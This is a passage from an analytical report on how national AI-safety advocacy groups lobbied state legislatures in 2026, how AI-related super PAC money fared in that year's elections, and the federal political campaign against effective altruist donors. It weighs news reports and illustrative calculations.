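The newspaper reported on the groups' work in each state only after the bill there had stalled, so its reports cannot have caused those failures. The Tennessee bill, however, was still moving when the report on Utah was published. That report was public by 19 March and named both groups, so any Tennessee legislator who searched for them could have found it. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows no opposition in the later committee votes on 25 and 30 March or the floor vote on 16 April, and the House added sponsors on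 24 March, 1 April and 16 April. If the report had hurt the groups badly, some sponsors would probably have withdrawn or some members would have voted no. However, few legislators may have read it.

The three bills together received 147 votes in favor and none against, counting some Tennessee members more than once. But leaders stopped two of the bills without a recorded vote, and the third ran out of time. A legislative leader who distrusts a bill's backers can set it aside without giving a reason, so unanimous committee votes are weaker evidence of acceptance than they seem.

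Legislators also continued to side publicly with national groups after the reports appeared. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington group that supports AI regulation, hosts the letter on its website.

### How the groups replied

Encode and the Secure AI Project did not deny the gift, the lobbying or the polls. Billen told the Washington Examiner that Encode was nonpartisan and had worked with policymakers and survivors' parents from both parties to "help craft" policy in Utah. He noted that Encode had supported Ted Cruz and the Trump administration in passing the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties and that the public overwhelmingly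 agreed with it.

These replies address the most important accusation. The Washington Examiner objected less to the groups being from elsewhere than to their being left-wing. It cited staff members' past jobs with Democrats, donors who support Democrats, and an old blog post criticising the federal immigration agency. Cruz had likewise attacked FPF for promoting "equity" rather than for where it was based. The Texas Public Policy Foundation helped with the Texas bill without attracting similar criticism, but it is both local and conservative, so its case doesn't show which of the two mattered. The R Street Institute is a clearer case, because it is a national organisation that intervened in several states' debates and FPF's critics did not treat it as an intruder.

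This makes the groups' funding more dangerous in Nebraska than in Illinois, since party labels influence legislators more than unfamiliar donors' names do. Praising Cruz is a sensible way to answer the charge of partisanship, but it doesn't address voters' questions about who funds the groups.

Groups can also make things worse by changing or removing their old statements. FPF rewrote its press release, and Encode's post about immigration no longer appears on its website. Critics then presented both changes as attempts to hide something. Removing a statement lets opponents criticize the removal as well as the statement itself. A group can avoid the second criticism by leaving the statement up and explaining that its views or priorities have changed.

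### Local lobbyists and groups with a state's name

Groups accused of being outsiders often hire people whom legislators know. Curtis had led the Utah House as a Republican, so he could get meetings and explain how the chamber worked. The Dossier called him Republican "cover". But lobbyists must register and name their clients, and the Washington Examiner used public records to trace them. Legislators should assume that a client is paying any registered lobbyist they meet. Hiring a lobbyist they know therefore reduces the disadvantage of being from elsewhere, with little risk of deceiving anyone.

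Hiring local lobbyists has limits as a remedy. Curtis, a former House speaker, could not keep HB 286 alive once the current leaders had decided to set it aside, though he should have had better access to them than almost anyone. Local lobbyists may not impress voters either. In September 2026, 40 Utahns met in a citizens' assembly to discuss AI policy, and one of their demands, "Learn from experts, not from lobbyists", became the headline of KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026). Sharing a law firm also weakens the groups' claim to be two separate supporters.

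Naming a group after a state is riskier. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work from Washington and San Francisco, run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety. Its main message has been the poll showing support for the bill. A resident would assume that Tennesseans founded the group and decide what it does. If they neither run it nor pay for it, and the group does not make this plain, it fits the definition of astroturf. Having some local supporters would not change that, because almost any campaign can find them.

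The experiments on front groups suggest that such a name helps with people who do not know who runs the group, and backfires with people who find out. Suppose it raises support for a bill by 3 points among the first kind of voter and lowers it by 10 among the second. If *x* is the share who find out, the name helps only while

3 × (1 − *x*) > 10 × *x*,

which means while *x* is below 3 ÷ 13, or about 23%. Few voters follow state lobbying closely enough for that many to learn the truth, but most legislators probably would. If 90% of legislators found out and reacted as voters do, the name would lower support among them by 8.7 points. The figures are invented, but they show why a name that works in advertisements can be a bad choice for a group that also needs to persuade a committee.

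The unanimous votes in Tennessee's House show no such loss, but the newspaper revealed who ran the group only after the last vote. Sceptical legislators will know this the next time the bill comes up. The groups could reduce the risk by stating on the group's home page who runs and funds it. Opponents would then have nothing to expose, though the groups might lose a little support from voters.

Nebraska offers a better model. The attorney general's office, the Family Alliance and the Catholic Conference testified under their own names. All three existed before LB 1083 and would have to live with its consequences. Critics can say that a national group recruited such allies, but not that it invented them. Such allies may also ask for changes to the bill, and a national group that wants the same text in every state may find that harder to accept than paying a local law firm.

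## The 2026 elections and the federal campaign against effective altruist funders

Three authors of frontier AI safety bills ran for higher office in 2026. Doug Fiefia of Utah won a Republican primary for the state senate, Scott Wiener of California won a seat in the US House, and Alex Bores of New York narrowly lost a primary for another House seat. Dozens of other candidates had AI money spent for or against them.

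These races are a weak test of whether voters punish candidates for their funders, because the AI groups chose whom to support, often backing candidates who were already likely to win, and each race had its own incumbents, scandals and local quarrels.

### Doug Fiefia's primary in Utah

On 23 June Fiefia, whose HB 286 had died in the state House in March, beat Senator Dan McCay, a fellow Republican. Leading the Future had supported McCay, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Axios reported that Fiefia made AI super PACs and rich technology donors an issue in his campaign.

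Local analysts explained the result without mentioning AI money. Taylor Morgan, a public affairs consultant, said in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* that Fiefia was a strong challenger who raised money, spent it well and worked harder than any state senate candidate he had seen in a long time. Damon Cann, a political scientist, told KUER in *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* that some voters resented McCay's part in redesigning the state flag. He also said Fiefia was popular in the part of the district he already represented.

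Incumbents also did badly. Stuart Adams became the first sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah history to lose a primary, and a third legislator lost as well. Adams had helped advance a huge data centre project in Box Elder County, and two county commissioners who had voted for it also lost. Leah Murray, another political scientist, told KSL she saw a "real anti-incumbency wave". Anger at the data centre may have helped Fiefia indirectly, by making voters warier of technology companies. But Representative Blake Moore, who declined to oppose the project outright, still beat a challenger who had made it a central issue.

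The race is better evidence about harm by association. Fiefia had taken $10,000 from Encode, and in March the Washington Examiner publicised the gift as part of a left-wing campaign in a Republican state. Republican primary voters, who had the most reason to mind, nominated him three months later. Many of them had probably never heard of the gift, so it could still have hurt him among those who had, though not enough to lose him the nomination.

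### Alex Bores and the most expensive House primary

Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat on the same day. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him. A separate super PAC set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million supporting Bores. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

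Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, so voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man. Leading the Future did not attack Lasher as it had attacked Bores. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether supporting the act lost anyone votes.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode had sponsored similar laws and had an interest in that account. Bores also benefited from $15 million of supportive advertising, which could explain much of his rise even without a backlash. Candidates who start with little name recognition also often gain as a campaign goes on.

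It is just as hard to say how much the spending in support of Bores hurt him. He blamed his defeat on "a handful of oligarchs", but his own side had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and much of its money traced back to people at a rival AI company. Voters who disliked AI companies choosing their representative had reason to object to both camps, and Lasher, whom neither camp had championed, was the natural choice for them. The close finish fits that explanation, but it also fits voters simply preferring Lasher.

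Leading the Future may have cared less about winning the seat than about warning other candidates. Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that these super PACs mainly want to send a message to candidates who might favour stricter rules. Legislators in other states could take the result as a warning or as encouragement. A candidate who had written an AI bill lost after an $8 million attack, but he came far closer than expected, and the seat went to another supporter of the bill.

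### The safety side spent more

Leading the Future had raised more than its opponents had disclosed, but groups that favour stricter AI rules spent more on the elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used Transformer's tracker to count $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. Groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million of this, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million spent by groups that favour light regulation. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a total of $48 million for the safety side by mid-October, including donations by individuals, some of them researchers at AI companies.

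These totals cover only federal races. State committees such as Meta's file their reports elsewhere, so the industry probably did better in state elections than the totals suggest. Still, the totals weaken the defence that safety donors merely offset a richer lobby, because the donors did more than offset it in congressional races.

Fear of the AI industry's political spending motivated some of the donations to oppose it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruist community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had shaped most candidates' positions on regulation. He gave to both parties.

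Leading the Future lost a planned second donation of $25 million for a related reason. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew it partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. This is the largest documented loss of support in the AI election fights, and it was on the industry's side. But it is only partly a legitimacy cost, since staff may have objected to the network's opposition to AI rules as well as to their president paying for it.

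The network also held back in the autumn. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) linked the industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. But the network said it was committed to an effort over several elections, so it may have been saving money for later ones. It ended the cycle with just over $20 million.

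### The November results

The table lists seven contested races in which AI groups spent money. The sums come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and include some spending on the candidates' primaries.

| Race | Groups favouring light regulation | Groups favouring stricter rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D), by 4.4 points |
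| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint | Sam Forstag (D), by about 6 points |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D), by about 3 points |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D), by 5.1 points |
| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
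| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R), by 6.6 points |

Every result could have been predicted from the candidates' parties alone. A Democrat won each of the six races that had a Democrat listed, and the one Republican winner faced an independent. AI groups' spending was a worse predictor. Groups favouring stricter rules got the result they wanted in four of the six races they spent on, and groups on the other side did so in one of four.

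Florida's 25th District is the most useful case because the industry's network backed the Democrat and the safety network backed the Republican, with neither following its usual party pattern. The Democrat won, although the safety network spent more than three times as much as the industry's network.

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effects of this wave and of the AI money are hard to separate. Public First backed candidates in both parties. Its Democratic candidates won, including Wiener, while its Republican candidates mostly lost. A Democratic wave would produce that result even if no voter knew or cared about AI money.

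Other groups set out to defeat candidates they saw as allies of the AI industry. Tomorrow Together, which a former Kamala Harris campaign official helps to lead, opposed six candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors, opposed five. All eleven targets lost, although Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the groups beat ten people and not eleven. Nine were Republicans. If each of the nine already had an 80% chance of losing, and the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose was

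0.8⁹ ≈ 13%.

The same national swing affected all the races, so a clean sweep was more likely than if they had been independent. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that the groups' advertisements worked. A Republican collapse cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but one race is also weak evidence, and an incumbent can lose for many reasons besides advertisements.

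Win rates also depend on which races a group enters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined the claim by Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, that it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. A state legislator who feared such a network because of its record would have been reacting mostly to races that its candidates were going to win anyway.

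### "Data Center Darline"

In South Carolina, Andrews attacked her opponent, Graham, over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". The industry spent more on this race than on any other competitive general election race. Estimates of its spending on Graham range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day.

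The nickname combined objections to the money and the policy. A voter who worried about her electricity bill could vote against Graham without caring who paid for the advertisements. Seven in ten Americans opposed data centres being built near them, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which gives a rough idea of how much AI mattered. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters cited other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which had a strong incentive to claim a larger effect. The poll result also does not show that campaign money influenced votes.

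### How the donors became a target

While the AI industry's donors were becoming unpopular, the federal government turned on the effective altruist funders on the other side. These funders had been criticised before. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased software, to distant catastrophes, and that the rules the movement favoured would protect the leading developers from competitors.

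The complaint about the fellows resembled the one about Mark Zuckerberg's election grants more than the one about lobbying for bills, because the fellows worked inside public offices. Later critics applied it to state legislation, first in the fight over California's SB 1047 and then in Utah. By 2026 they claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's fortune had influenced the text of a bill through a network of nonprofits.

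Senior officials joined the criticism in September 2026, after prominent people in the AI industry had called for slower development. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". The president's adviser David Sacks referred to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations that wanted tougher regulation.

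The campaign soon moved from the philosophy to particular people. On 15 September Fox News published *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell 2026). A day later the Washington Examiner reported Sacks's suggestion that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The resignation had set off much of the new debate. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo 2026) reports that Trump's allies began the following week to present Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the face of AI "doomerism".

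Some of the attacks on secretive donors may also have had undisclosed sponsors. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid over more than a year to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a critic of the AI companies, and it infers most of the payments from patterns in the posts. It does not show that anyone paid for the officials' statements.

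The officials mostly used "effective altruist" as a political label. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of the movement's members placed themselves on the left, and describes them as young, highly educated and easy to caricature as elitist. The label therefore works like the party names in the experiments on legislators, and most Republican legislators have probably known since September what the White House thinks of effective altruists.

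### Replies from the movement and criticism from the left

Effective altruism has no leader who could answer for it. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He said that for many years global health had received much more of its money than AI had, and he saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement. The funding history answers the charge that the movement cares only about robots, but not the complaint that a few donors have too much say over law.

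Amodei had early links with effective altruism but now denies being part of it. Scribner reports that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, so denying membership will not satisfy someone asking about connections.

Public First Action had already tried to shed the partisan label two months before the federal campaign. In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

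Many critics on the left think the same donors are too close to AI companies, whereas the right accuses them of inventing dangers in order to regulate those companies. Gyauch-Lewis had mainly criticized effective altruism's appeal to the Silicon Valley elite. The groups that Gage calls AI populists believe the problem is who controls AI, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money politically toxic. Taken literally, that aim covers Anthropic's $40 million as well as Andreessen's $25 million. In practice, the populists and the safety groups wanted many of the same candidates to lose, and Guardrails itself takes money from AI-industry employees.

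A legislator who supports strict rules can therefore face hostility to her allies' funders from both the left and the right. She could lose votes in a Republican primary over her link to a supposedly left-wing movement, and in a Democratic primary over her link to an AI company.

### Whether the campaign reached the statehouses

Reports of the September campaign describe posts, interviews and a White House memo that accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to its concern for farmed animals. Scribner, Forlini and eNCA report no investigation, lawsuit or new restriction on the groups. Rhetoric can still do damage, as the Future of Privacy Forum's withdrawal from its working group showed. But the forum also received federal grants, while most AI safety groups rely on private money.

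Public opinion did not clearly shift toward the officials' view. Forlini suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A single poll cannot establish growth, and any growth could also be due to the warnings that the heads of AI companies issued in the same weeks. The poll does show that the campaign had not persuaded most people that the danger was a hoax.

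State lawmakers were already moving towards regulation. According to PYMNTS's summary of Politico's report, dated 2 September, lawmakers increasingly saw fighting the industry as an electoral advantage. Even Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, the start-up lobby that campaigned against the RAISE Act, said lawmakers were drawn to the issue as polling on AI grew more negative. Fiefia said he planned to revive the proposal behind HB 286. In Maryland, Senator Katie Fry Hester, whose earlier AI bills had stalled, expected a children's chatbot bill to do better in 2027.

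This report appeared almost two weeks before the Defense Department's post, so it cannot show that legislators were undeterred by the campaign, but it does describe the situation beforehand. The lawmakers it quotes had already seen the attacks on Encode in Utah, the president's order against state laws and Leading the Future's threats, and the mood had still shifted in favour of regulation.

According to the same summary, groups that favour tougher rules now have enough money to keep lobbyists in statehouses year-round, which could make the donors matter more. Some of the groups' support is connected to Anthropic, and industry critics say the company wants rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic replies that its proposals apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would not burden start-ups. That answers the charge for small firms, but Anthropic might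 still bear the rules more easily than another large developer.

Most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by September, so they had few chances to reject a bill over its links to effective altruism. The sessions that open in January 2027 will provide the first real evidence. Utah will be especially informative because Fiefia's bill would return with many of the same backers, under a new Senate president, after the effective altruist label has become familiar. If a leader who was willing to hear HB 286 in 2026 refuses a similar bill and names effective altruists as the reason, that would be a legitimacy cost.

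### What Anthropic's stock listing could add

The number of rich people with an interest in AI safety may soon grow sharply. WYSU reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning very large stock listings. Staff at a private company may hold valuable shares but can sell them only when the company arranges it. After a listing, they can sell on any trading day once any initial ban on sales ends. US tax law also generally lets donors deduct the full market value of listed shares given to a private foundation, but only the original cost of unlisted shares.

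Many of Anthropic's staff and founders intend to give. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Most of that may go to medicine, poverty or animals. Even a small share would be large by the standards of state politics:

advocacy money per year = value of shares × share given away × share for AI advocacy ÷ years.

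To use invented figures, if the founders and staff owned shares worth $100 billion, gave away half over 20 years, and directed 2% of the gifts to AI advocacy, that advocacy would receive $50 million a year. This is slightly more than the safety side's reported total for the whole 2026 election cycle. At 10%, it would receive $250 million a year. Both amounts would shrink in proportion if the share price fell. By comparison, Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska over one session.

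Existing donors are also becoming more ambitious. Fox News reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Critics have so far been able to describe the movement's money as one man's because Moskovitz supplied so much of it. A listing would create hundreds of donors who could disagree with him and with each other, which would partly answer the complaint about concentrated philanthropy.

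It would also tie more of the money to a single company. A thousand Anthropic employees may each judge a bill for themselves, but they learned about AI in the same place and their wealth depends on the same share price. Donors who still hold their shares gain if a law favours Anthropic over its rivals, even if they have promised to give the proceeds away, because a higher price would mean more money for the causes they care about. They no longer gain this way once they, or a foundation they gave the shares to, have sold them.
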